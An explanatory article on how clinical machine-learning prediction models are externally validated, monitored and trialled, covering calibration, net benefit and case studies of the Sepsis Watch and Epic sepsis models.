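# External validation, monitoring and randomised trials for machine learning in healthcare

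## The argument for three kinds of evidence

Machine learning is a way of building software that finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new ones. In healthcare the examples are usually patient records or medical images, and the result is often a prediction model, which uses a patient's data to estimate the probability of an outcome such as a fracture on an X-ray or death after surgery. Newer systems use large language models, which read and write text, to draft notes or comment on a clinician's plan. Both kinds can serve as clinical decision support, which gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or advice about a particular patient.

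Developers normally test a model first on patients held back from the dataset used to build it. This is internal validation, and most models get no further testing. Yuan (2024), in *Toward real‐world deployment of machine learning for health care*, argued that testing should continue and called three further steps "indispensable". External validation tests the finished model on patients from another place, period or population, usually with existing records. Continual monitoring, as Yuan calls it, runs the model on new patients in the hospital that plans to use it. A randomised controlled trial randomly assigns patients, clinicians or sites to care with or without the model and compares the results. Yuan proposed running the trial in the four phases used in drug research.

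The argument is easier to judge as four separate claims that someone might make about a model:

1. It is accurate on the data its developers had.
2. It is accurate on patients elsewhere.
3. It is accurate here and now, on the patients of the hospital that wants it.
4. Using it makes care better.

Internal validation provides evidence about the first claim, and external validation about the second. The third needs a test on local patients, repeated from time to time because the claim is about the present. The fourth needs a comparison of care with and without the model. Yuan's argument rests on the premise that evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next. Explaining why requires a few terms, because a model can be accurate in one sense and very inaccurate in another.

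### What "accurate" means

A test's sensitivity is the share of sick patients it flags, and its specificity is the share of well patients it does not flag. If 50 of 1,000 patients (5%) have a disease, a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% flags 40 of the 50 sick patients and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 well ones. A clinician therefore sees 135 alarms, of which 40 are correct. That share, about 30%, is the positive predictive value (PPV).

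Now take the same test to a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease.

| Per 1,000 patients | 5% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 50 | 10 |
| True alarms | 40 | 8 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 95 | 99 |
| PPV | 30% | 7% |

The test has not changed, but more than nine in ten of its alarms are now false. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives the general rule that sensitivity and specificity stay stable for practical purposes, while PPV changes with prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease.

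The rule is somewhat simplified. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, point out that when a test moves from a high-prevalence population to one where the disease is rarer, its sensitivity typically falls and its specificity rises. If sensitivity in the second clinic fell to 70% and specificity rose to 95%, there would be 7 true alarms and about 50 false ones, for a PPV of roughly 12%, which is better than 7% but still far below 30%.

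Whether such a PPV is tolerable depends on what clinicians do in response to an alarm. Suppose they would accept up to nine false alarms to catch one case. Net benefit, a score based on that ratio, is then the number of true alarms minus one ninth of the number of false ones. The test's net benefit per 1,000 patients is about 29 in the first clinic (40 minus 10.6) and minus 3 in the second (8 minus 11), so the second clinic would do better to act on no patients than to act on the test.

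Most prediction models return a risk between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which that risk raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more patients who have the outcome but also raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. The AUROC measures only discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients by risk, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged.

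Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match observed outcome rates, which the AUROC does not. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the harm poor calibration can cause. If doctors offer a biopsy once the predicted risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%, and the model overestimates risk, many men will have unnecessary biopsies. The guidance in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) therefore includes the AUROC, a calibration plot and a measure such as net benefit in the core set that every study should report.

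These measures suit a model that outputs a risk. When a system writes free text, evaluators more often have clinicians grade its answers, but the four claims apply in the same way.

### Why no claim supports the next

Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detects fractures on hip X-rays. Its developers had 17,587 images from 6,768 patients and held some back at random for internal validation. On those images, the model's AUROC was 0.78. It fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture and non-fracture images from patients matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls. When they also matched on the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Much of the model's success had come from clues about the scanner and the urgency of the order. The held-back images contained the same clues, so internal validation could not expose the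 problem. The model could perform much worse in a hospital that takes all its X-rays on one scanner.

Some models perform well on outside patients, but the internal score is a poor guide to which ones will. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of 45 studies on predicting sepsis and related complications after major abdominal surgery, includes one model whose AUROC fell from 0.78 internally to 0.60 on outside patients and another whose AUROC went from 0.738 to 0.730. A hospital choosing between them by internal score would have picked the model that did worse on outside patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose median c-statistic (the AUROC, when the outcome is yes or no) was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 elsewhere. Only about a third of that drop arose because the outside patients resembled one another more, which makes them harder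 to rank by risk.

Even if the hip model does well on average at other hospitals, its performance can vary widely between them, so a good average over five hospitals would be weak evidence of how it will perform at a sixth. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) reports that a detector of abnormal chest X-rays, with its threshold fixed, had a specificity ranging from 0.566 to 1.000 across five independent datasets. Among 950 well patients, the lowest specificity would produce 412 false alarms and the highest would produce none.

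A model's calibration can also worsen over time while its AUROC stays about the same. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues summarise its performance in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At first, the model predicted an average risk of 5.6% when 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6% when 2.8% died, more than two and a half times the actual rate. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so monitoring that alone would not have revealed the problem. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that a single external validation is "only a snapshot", and that calibration is usually more fragile than discrimination. Internal validation is an especially weak check on calibration because it uses the same population to which the developers fitted the model.

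The step from the third claim to the fourth differs from the earlier steps because accuracy is no longer in doubt. Even if the hip model is accurate in this hospital this month, the radiologists may already spot every fracture it flags, or the flag may arrive after the surgeon has looked at the film. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler version of this problem in models that read patient records. A doctor who suspects that a patient is deteriorating orders a blood test, and the order goes into the record. A model that has learned to treat such orders as a warning will predict deterioration well, but will tell the doctor little that the doctor did not already suspect. The paper cites work on about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models given only administrative data and traces of staff activity, without laboratory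 results, vital signs or clinical notes, came close to published benchmarks for full-record models. External validation may not catch this problem, since doctors in other hospitals also order tests when they are worried.

Even an accurate and new prediction helps only if someone can act on it. Si, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *From bedside to bench*, note that an accurate model of who will develop psychosis may have limited preventive value at present because there are few effective ways to prevent psychosis, though they think it could still help in planning care. Kelly and colleagues cite a randomised trial of software that interpreted fetal heart-rate traces during labour, which found no improvement in outcomes for mothers or babies.

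That trial also shows a gap in Yuan's third step. Yuan recommends trials that compare how accurately and quickly clinicians reach a diagnosis with and without the model. Accuracy and speed are process outcomes, which measure what clinicians do, whereas patient outcomes, such as death or complications, measure what happens to patients. A trial can show that a model improves process outcomes without showing whether it improves patient outcomes. Yuan's design mostly tests the weaker form of the fourth claim, which concerns process outcomes, but Kelly and colleagues wanted future trials to aim for the stronger form, which concerns patient outcomes.

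### Two meanings of "monitoring"

Yuan's second step is ambiguous. Yuan describes it as a test on incoming patients, run for a set period before any trial, in the hospital that will use the model. The test must not interfere with clinical decisions. The example is a study at Cincinnati Children's Hospital Medical Center, where researchers ran software in real time to identify candidates for epilepsy surgery and two specialists manually reviewed every patient it selected. But Yuan also expects the step to detect drift (change over time in the patients or the data that can make a model less accurate), control quality and raise an alarm when the model departs from its normal behaviour. These tasks mostly apply to a model in daily use, and one of the papers Yuan cites for the step evaluates a tool that a hospital had already implemented.

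Most authors use "monitoring" to mean watching a model in daily use. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, use "continual monitoring" for watching a model after its integration into clinical practice, and propose dedicated hospital units to do it. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, also write about performance after clinical adoption.

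The difference affects what evidence anyone can require, and when. A model is deployed once its output can influence patients' care. Surveillance of a deployed model cannot begin before then, so a hospital can require a surveillance plan before deployment, but can require the evidence itself only as a condition of continued use. A hospital can also run the model with its output hidden from the people treating the patients, and can finish that run before anyone relies on the model. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) calls this a "silent trial".

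From here on, "silent test" means that hidden run, and "monitoring" means only the repeated measurement of a model's inputs, outputs, accuracy and use after deployment. In these terms, Yuan's sequence is external validation, a silent test and a trial, with monitoring for as long as the model stays in use. The silent test provides evidence about the third claim at launch, and monitoring provides it afterwards.

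### How far practice follows the argument

Little of this was new in 2024. Kelly and colleagues, all Google employees, had already called for prospective studies, external validation, randomised trials and surveillance once a product is on the market. They presented these as a list of challenges rather than a fixed sequence. They cited a review in which only 6% of 516 studies of medical-imaging algorithms included external validation.

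Later counts are not much more encouraging. Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025), in *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, followed 109 articles from 1995 to 2020 that presented new models. Eighteen of the models had an external validation after publication, and one had a study of its impact on care. Survey responses covered 34 of the articles, and respondents said that clinicians had used 17 of the models. Of those 17, four had an external validation after publication and none had an impact study. The survey is small, and the models are regression formulas, which are older and simpler than most of what is now called AI. Hospitals may also have run unpublished tests. Still, clinicians did not wait for published validation and impact studies before using the models.

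Feng (2026), in *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, looked at newer work, covering 177 studies of models that combine several data sources, such as a scan and a patient's history. None had tested its model prospectively, either silently or in a trial. Yet 84% of an older group of studies and an estimated 88% of a recent group claimed that the model was potentially useful in the clinic or would improve care. Outright claims of improved care were more common in studies with an external validation (24%) than in those without (9%). That comparison is exploratory, but it suggests that some researchers treat evidence for the second claim as if it settled the fourth. The word "validated" may encourage this. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that readers can wrongly take the word as a sign of approval for clinical use.

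Not everyone accepts that all three steps are necessary. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* argues for matching validation to a model's intended use instead of setting one minimum for all models. A hospital that builds a model for its own wards may need a test on its later patients and a silent test, but it does not need to test the model at other hospitals until it wants to share it. This seems right, because such a hospital does not claim that its model works elsewhere.

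Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, consider conventional randomised trials ill-suited to clinical AI because they are slow and their design stays fixed while the software keeps changing. Si and colleagues add that trials may be infeasible, or may miss some of a tool's effects on a hospital, and suggest before-and-after comparisons and time series as well. Both groups object to the conventional trial as the way to test the fourth claim, but neither proposes to infer better care from accuracy alone.

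## How external validation works

Validators check whether a model is accurate on patients elsewhere by comparing its predictions with what happened to them. Riley, Archer and colleagues demonstrate this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (2024) with a regression model that uses eight facts about a patient to predict the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. The development data covered 2,188 patients from the western United States, of whom 135 died. The validation data covered another 38,642 patients from the same drug trial.

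### Setting up the test

The validators first freeze the model, keeping its inputs, coefficients and software exactly as the developers left them, because refitting it to the new patients would produce a different model. This requires access to the model, which many developers do not provide. In *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025) found that only 37 of 109 articles on new regression models presented the final model. They followed the same articles over time and found that models with a published formula or score were later externally validated at about four times the rate of the others. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.6 to 11.2.

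The next step is to find patients similar to those on whom clinicians would use the model. Patients in convenient datasets often differ from this group. UK Biobank, a large research database, recruited only people aged 40 to 69, so validating a model on its data leaves the model's accuracy in younger and older patients unknown. A model meant for use before surgery should receive only information available before surgery, even if the records also include later results. Some patients will lack a value that the model needs. Few developers explain how to handle this, so validators may have to try several ways of filling in missing values.

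Temporal validation uses patients from the same place in a later period, and geographic validation uses patients from another place. Population validation uses a different kind of patient or setting, such as hospital inpatients when the developers used outpatients. One study can combine these types. The heart-attack example is a fairly easy geographic test because both groups of patients came from a single trial, with the same entry criteria and outcome definition. A good result in such similar patients is only weak evidence that the model would work in very different ones.

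Yuan describes three scenarios for outside data, of which only the first is external validation as defined here. In direct use, developers apply the frozen model to the new patients. In fine-tuning, they first continue its training on a large dataset from the new site. In gradual updating, they update the model as each batch of new data arrives. Fine-tuning and gradual updating test a method of adapting the model, so the score applies to the adapted version, and it is informative only if it comes from local patients whose data were not used in the adaptation. Adaptation may not close the whole gap between internal and external performance. In a 2023 study of sepsis models, Moor and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.84 internally and 0.76 at outside sites. Fine-tuning on a small local sample improved the outside result, but it stayed below the internal one.

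The validators must also define the outcome the same way the developers did. Van Calster and colleagues cite a review of 27 studies of models for delirium (acute confusion), in which some researchers used structured assessments and others searched patients' charts afterwards. Some checked once a day and others more often. These differences made the recorded rate of delirium vary widely. A model developed where staff check for delirium twice a day will seem to overestimate risk where they check once a day.

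### How many patients

The precision of a validation depends heavily on how many patients have the outcome. If 2% of patients have it, a sample of 5,000 contains only 100 events. Common rules of thumb are at least 100 events and 100 non-events, or 200 of each for a calibration plot. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend calculating the required sample size for each model instead. Researchers decide how wide a confidence interval they can accept for each performance measure, calculate the sample size needed for each, and use the largest.

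One example is a model that predicts which patients admitted with covid-19 will deteriorate, as 43% of them do. Estimating the AUROC precisely enough takes 347 patients, but estimating how well calibrated the model is across low and high risks takes 949, including 408 who deteriorate. Narrowing the confidence interval for that calibration measure from 0.3 to 0.2 would take 2,137 patients, because the interval's width shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

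Small validations can mislead in either direction. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 validations of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across the validations. A researcher who ran only one of them could have concluded that the model was poorly calibrated.

### Measuring calibration

Discrimination takes one number, the AUROC, which was 0.81 (0.80 to 0.82) for the heart-attack model. Calibration takes more. Statisticians usually fit a small regression to the validation data:

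logit P(Y = 1) = a + b · logit(predicted risk)

Here Y = 1 means that the patient had the outcome, and the logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of its odds. If a is 0 and b, the calibration slope, is 1, the predicted risks are right at every level on this measure. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

The heart-attack model's slope was 0.72 (0.70 to 0.75). If the intercept a were −0.72, a value chosen here for illustration, a predicted risk of 7% would be about right. But a predicted risk of 50% would correspond to a true risk of 33%, and a predicted risk of 1% to a true risk of 1.7%.

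The intercept a is hard to interpret when the slope b is not 1, so statisticians usually estimate it again with b fixed at 1 and call the result calibration-in-the-large. It is negative if predictions are too high on average and positive if they are too low. The ratio of observed to expected events is a simpler version of the same check. For the heart-attack model the ratio was 1.01, meaning about 1% more deaths occurred than the model predicted, even though the slope was poor.

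A model can also have a good slope but predict too few events. Riley and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether breast cancer will recur within five years. Its slope was 1.10, with an interval that included 1, but patients had 27% more recurrences than it predicted. Anyone who reported only the slope for this model, or only the ratio for the heart-attack model, would have missed the problem.

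Neither number shows at which predicted risks the errors occur, so validators also plot observed against predicted risk as a smooth curve. Many studies instead divide patients into ten groups and plot one point for each. In the heart-attack data, nine of those points fell below a predicted risk of 20%, and the tenth averaged everyone above 20% into a single point at about 40%. The worst errors were at even higher predicted risks, where the plot had no points.

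### Measuring usefulness: net benefit

Whether such errors matter depends on the decision. The general formula for net benefit at a risk threshold t is:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · t/(1−t)

TP is the number of true alarms, FP the number of false alarms and n the number of patients. The factor t/(1−t) is the weight given to each false alarm, and a threshold t of 10% gives the one ninth used earlier.

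At that threshold, the earlier clinic where 5% of patients had the disease could choose between three policies:

| Policy | True alarms | False alarms | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat those the test flags | 40 | 95 | 40 − 95/9 = 29 |
| Treat everyone | 50 | 950 | 50 − 950/9 = −56 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using the test is better than treating everyone or treating no one. It follows from the formula that the test beats treating no one whenever its PPV is higher than t. Treating everyone is harder to beat when t is low, because false alarms then do little harm compared with missed cases.

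In the validation by Riley and colleagues, the heart-attack model was better than treating everyone at every threshold, and better than treating no one at thresholds below 44%. Its poor slope did little harm because the errors were mostly at very high risks, where doctors would probably make the same decision without the model. The breast cancer model was no better than treating everyone at thresholds below 38%, so doctors who would offer treatment at a 20% risk of recurrence would gain nothing by consulting it.

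### Why accuracy falls elsewhere

One cause is overfitting. A model with many coefficients fitted to few events will pick up chance patterns that do not recur in new patients. Its predictions are then too extreme, and the slope falls below 1. This may be part of the heart-attack model's problem, as its developers estimated 10 coefficients from 135 deaths. *External validation of prognostic models predicting pre-eclampsia* found average slopes of 0.7 or less for 9 of 13 models of that pregnancy complication, and interpreted this as a general sign of overfitting. Careful internal validation can catch overfitting, because chance patterns also fail in held-back patients, but it is much less useful against the other causes.

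Case mix, the range of patients a hospital sees, can change a model's AUROC even if every predicted risk is correct. Suppose a model sorts patients into three levels of risk, and at each of two hospitals the share of patients at each level who have the outcome exactly matches the prediction. The AUROC can still differ between the hospitals if they have different proportions of patients at each level.

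| Predicted risk | Hospital A: patients (with outcome) | Hospital B: patients (with outcome) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 (20) | 200 (10) |
| 20% | 400 (80) | 700 (140) |
| 50% | 200 (100) | 100 (50) |
| Total | 1,000 (200) | 1,000 (200) |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The outcome is equally common in both hospitals, and the model is perfectly calibrated in both. The AUROC is lower in hospital B only because more of its patients have the same middling risk, which makes them harder to rank. A model can also score better in a hospital with a wider range of patient risk without being more accurate for any patient.

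Real changes of setting can be more drastic. Researchers developed the Wells score for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, by studying outpatients. According to *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, the score ranked inpatients by risk only slightly better than chance.

A disappointing AUROC can mean that the model is faulty or that the patients are harder to rank. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) try to separate these explanations by scoring how closely each outside patient resembles the development patients. They train a neural network to compress and then reconstruct the development data. If it reconstructs a new patient's data badly, that patient is unlike the development patients. They then measure the prediction model's accuracy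 separately in similar and dissimilar patients.

One study examined groups of patients within Dutch registry data when validating models that predict death after heart valve replacement through a catheter. In several settings, a model performed poorly overall but did as well in some groups as it had in internal validation. In others, its overall performance was acceptable even though it did badly in some groups. If a model fails even on patients similar to those it was developed on, a different case mix is unlikely to explain the failure. But a hospital that plans to use the model on all its patients still needs the overall result.

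Differences in measurement are another cause. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours in which the recorded use of hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0% to 20% depending on the clinician. A later survey found that clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy, and that some had asked about it more thoroughly than others. A model that uses this variable is therefore given different values for identical patients, depending on the clinician. More careful measurement can even make a model less accurate if the model was fitted to less careful measurements.

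The outcome can be as unreliable as the inputs. When seven expert radiologists each judged whether 100 chest X-rays showed pneumonia, they all agreed on only 52. Some of a model's apparent error in an external validation may therefore come from the people who labelled the images.

### Shortcuts

A model can also rely on a shortcut, as the hip-fracture model did with the scanner. The classic demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained an image model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH ones.

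On held-back images from both places together, the model's AUROC was 0.931. On images from a third source, in Indiana, it was 0.815. The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so that figure is imprecise (0.745 to 0.885), but three further results explain the drop:

- A rule that ignored the image entirely and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled images.
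- A separate model could identify the source hospital from the image alone in more than 99.9% of cases from those two hospitals.
- When the researchers tested the pneumonia model within each hospital, where knowing the hospital is no help, its AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

Zech and colleagues then built training sets with the same number of patients from each hospital and the same overall rate of pneumonia, varying only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model did better than one trained with equal rates on pooled internal images, but not on images from Indiana. The model trained with equal rates performed about as well in Indiana as internally.

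These models date from 2018, but the mechanism does not depend on their design. Any model that can detect where a patient came from can use that to predict the outcome if the outcome is more common in one place. Pooling data from many hospitals can make the problem worse if nobody checks the results within each hospital.

### Sepsis Watch at Summa Health

Sepsis Watch did much better in a recent test. Duke University built this neural network to warn emergency departments of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its developers trained it on records from 2014 and 2015, and Duke has used it since 2018. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 visits by 101,584 adults to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The visits took place in 2020 and 2021,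 so the test was both a geographic and a temporal validation. It also moved the model from an academic centre to community hospitals.

The preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* tested the model on past records as if it were live, running it once an hour for up to 36 hours. An alarm counted as true if the patient met the criteria for sepsis within the next 12 hours. After each alarm, the model raised no more alarms for that patient for eight hours. A patient met the criteria if three things coincided: at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast heart rate; an order for a blood culture; and evidence of organ damage. The researchers excluded patients who met these criteria within an hour of arrival.

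| Emergency department | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | PPV at threshold 0.6 | Sensitivity at threshold 0.6 | Alarms per day at threshold 0.6 | Sensitivity if PPV is set to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 3.8% | 0.919 | 19.5% | 84% | 29 | 76% |
| Barberton | 3.7% | 0.906 | 18.6% | 82% | 12 | 71% |
| Green | 1.0% | 0.960 | 12.8% | 91% | 3 | 27% |
| Wadsworth | 1.9% | 0.928 | 17.9% | 86% | 3 | 61% |

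Valan and colleagues conclude that performance was robust and varied little between sites. That is fair for the AUROCs, which were at least as high as most of those reported from Duke. But Green, which has the highest AUROC, also has the lowest PPV, because sepsis is rare there. If one alarm in five had to be correct, the model would catch only 27% of Green's cases. Green is a standalone department that sends few patients to intensive care. Its AUROC may be high partly because many of its patients were plainly not septic and therefore easy to rank low.

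The number of alarms also depends heavily on the threshold. At Akron City, a threshold of 0.1 would catch nearly every case but raise 147 alarms a day, about 47 for every true one. At 0.6 there would be 29 a day, with an average warning of 4.2 hours for the cases caught. (The preprint's text also includes a figure of 7 alarms a day at a PPV of 20%, which is too few for the number of sepsis cases reported.) By the rule above, a PPV of 19.5% gives a positive net benefit only if staff would accept slightly more than four false alarms for each true one.

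The study reports no calibration, so readers cannot tell whether a score of 0.6 means a 60% risk, though the PPVs suggest that it does not. Several of the researchers work at the Duke institute that developed the model. The four hours of warning are hard to interpret because a blood culture order is part of the definition of sepsis, so a doctor may already have suspected an infection and ordered a culture before the alarm. The researchers call for a silent test to choose the threshold and for prospective studies of the effect on care.

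### How often anyone does this

Arshi and colleagues followed 109 regression models, of which only 25 (23%) were ever externally validated, counting validations in the original article. The estimated chance of external validation within ten years of publication was 16%. In a companion count, they estimated that researchers published about 148,000 articles on new models, including machine-learning models, and about 36,000 on external validations between 1995 and 2020. The total number of articles on new models had reached nearly 250,000 by 2024.

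*Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* found external validation in a third of the studies it reviewed, often with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.1 lower than in internal validation. *Before Sepsis Strikes* found a strict external or temporal test in 15 of 45 studies, but only nine explicitly analysed calibration. These proportions from reviews of newer work are higher than those in the older sample, but each review covers a single field, so the comparison is loose.

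Independent tests are rarer still. *Artificial intelligence in the risk prediction models of cardiovascular disease* covered 486 models, of which 106 were externally validated, in every case by the developers in the article that introduced the model. *Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models* examined 140 articles in three radiology journals. All of them introduced new models, and none tested an existing one.

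### Whether a model can ever be "validated"

Van Calster and colleagues object to calling a prediction model "validated". Patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time, so good results at dozens of recent sites would not guarantee good results at the next one. They also object to pass marks such as an AUROC above 0.7, which have no scientific basis, and to journals that require "an external validation" in every article about a new model. Developers can meet that requirement by reporting only the one outside dataset on which their model did well.

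None of this makes validation pointless, and Van Calster and colleagues want more of it. Their answer is to test a model at many sites and report how much the results vary. The usual tool is a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result at a new, similar site should fall. On a suitable scale it is approximately:

average ± 2 · √(τ² + SE²)

SE measures uncertainty about the average, and τ² is the variance of true performance between sites. A confidence interval for the average uses only SE, so it narrows as sites are added. The prediction interval for a new site also includes τ², which limits how narrow it can get because adding hospitals doesn't reduce the true differences between them.

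Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts death in hospital from covid-19, which researchers tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. The average ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.65, with a prediction interval of 0.23 to 1.89. If the model gave patients at a new hospital an average risk of 20%, their actual death rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 38%. A hospital could not safely use the model's risk estimates without checking them on its own patients.

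Models can vary less than this. The four Summa departments had similar AUROCs, although they belong to one health system. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 for the updated Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product, across four separate US health systems. Four sites are too few to estimate τ well, however, and the quality of a prediction interval also depends on what studies report. *Prediction models for incident stroke in the community*, a 2026 meta-analysis, could not pool calibration results because too few studies had reported them. The interval is valid only if the new hospital resembles those already tested, and a rural clinic may not if all the others were university hospitals.

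### What stays unknown without it

If nobody tests a model on outside patients, a high internal score could mean that it has learned to recognise the disease or that it has learned patterns specific to the hospital that supplied the data. Checks within the development data can expose only the shortcuts that someone thinks to look for, as with the scanners and the hip fractures. It is also unknown how inaccurate the predicted risks would be elsewhere and how many alarms a given threshold would raise there.

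A hospital can settle much of this for itself by testing the model on its own patients before use, which Van Calster and colleagues recommend even for models that performed well elsewhere. But a test at one hospital can't measure how much performance varies between hospitals. The developers still wouldn't know in which settings the model fails, and the next hospital considering it would have little idea what to expect.

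## A sepsis model validated after hospitals had adopted it

Epic Systems supplies many US hospitals with electronic health records and prediction models that run inside them. It released its sepsis model in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The software gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert to staff. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 in the model's documentation.

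*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system, when hundreds of US hospitals were already using it. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, and the model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations but caught only 843 of those with sepsis. That is a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%, so clinicians would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of those 843 had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

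Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before real use and had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. It also said that the model would probably have found those 183 patients in real time. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but the model already missed 67% of cases at the low threshold, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

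### Why the developer's figure was higher

Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, gave two reasons in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and billing practices differ between hospitals and departments. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way is trained to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis, and attributed the disagreement to how each side defined sepsis and its onset.

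The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. Like the blood-test orders described earlier, these reflect what the doctor already suspects. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. They evaluated the model three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. They counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs of treatment.

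| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 includes scores from patients who already had sepsis, when a prediction is no longer useful. The 0.47 is no better than chance. In 85% of hospitalisations with sepsis, clinicians had ordered treatment or tests before the patient met the sepsis criteria, so the last row describes the usual situation.

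Part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 occurred because less information is available about a patient early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so more than half of Epic's drop might have happened even without the orders. Still, the comparison model did about as well as Epic's on scores from before the onset of sepsis, even though it ignored clinicians' orders.

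### Results from other hospitals

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled tests of Epic's models published up to August 2025. All the sepsis results are for version 1 of Epic's sepsis model.

| Epic model | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in external validations (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 (0.61 to 0.70) |
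| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 (0.76 to 0.80) |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 (0.68 to 0.73) |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 (0.67 to 0.83) |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 (0.54 to 0.68) |

The deterioration model performed about as well as Epic had reported, and the readmission model performed only slightly worse. The end-of-life figure probably understates the model's performance. Two of the three studies behind it included only patients with cancer, and such a narrow case mix tends to lower the AUROC. The third study, in people aged 65 or over, found an AUROC of 0.82.

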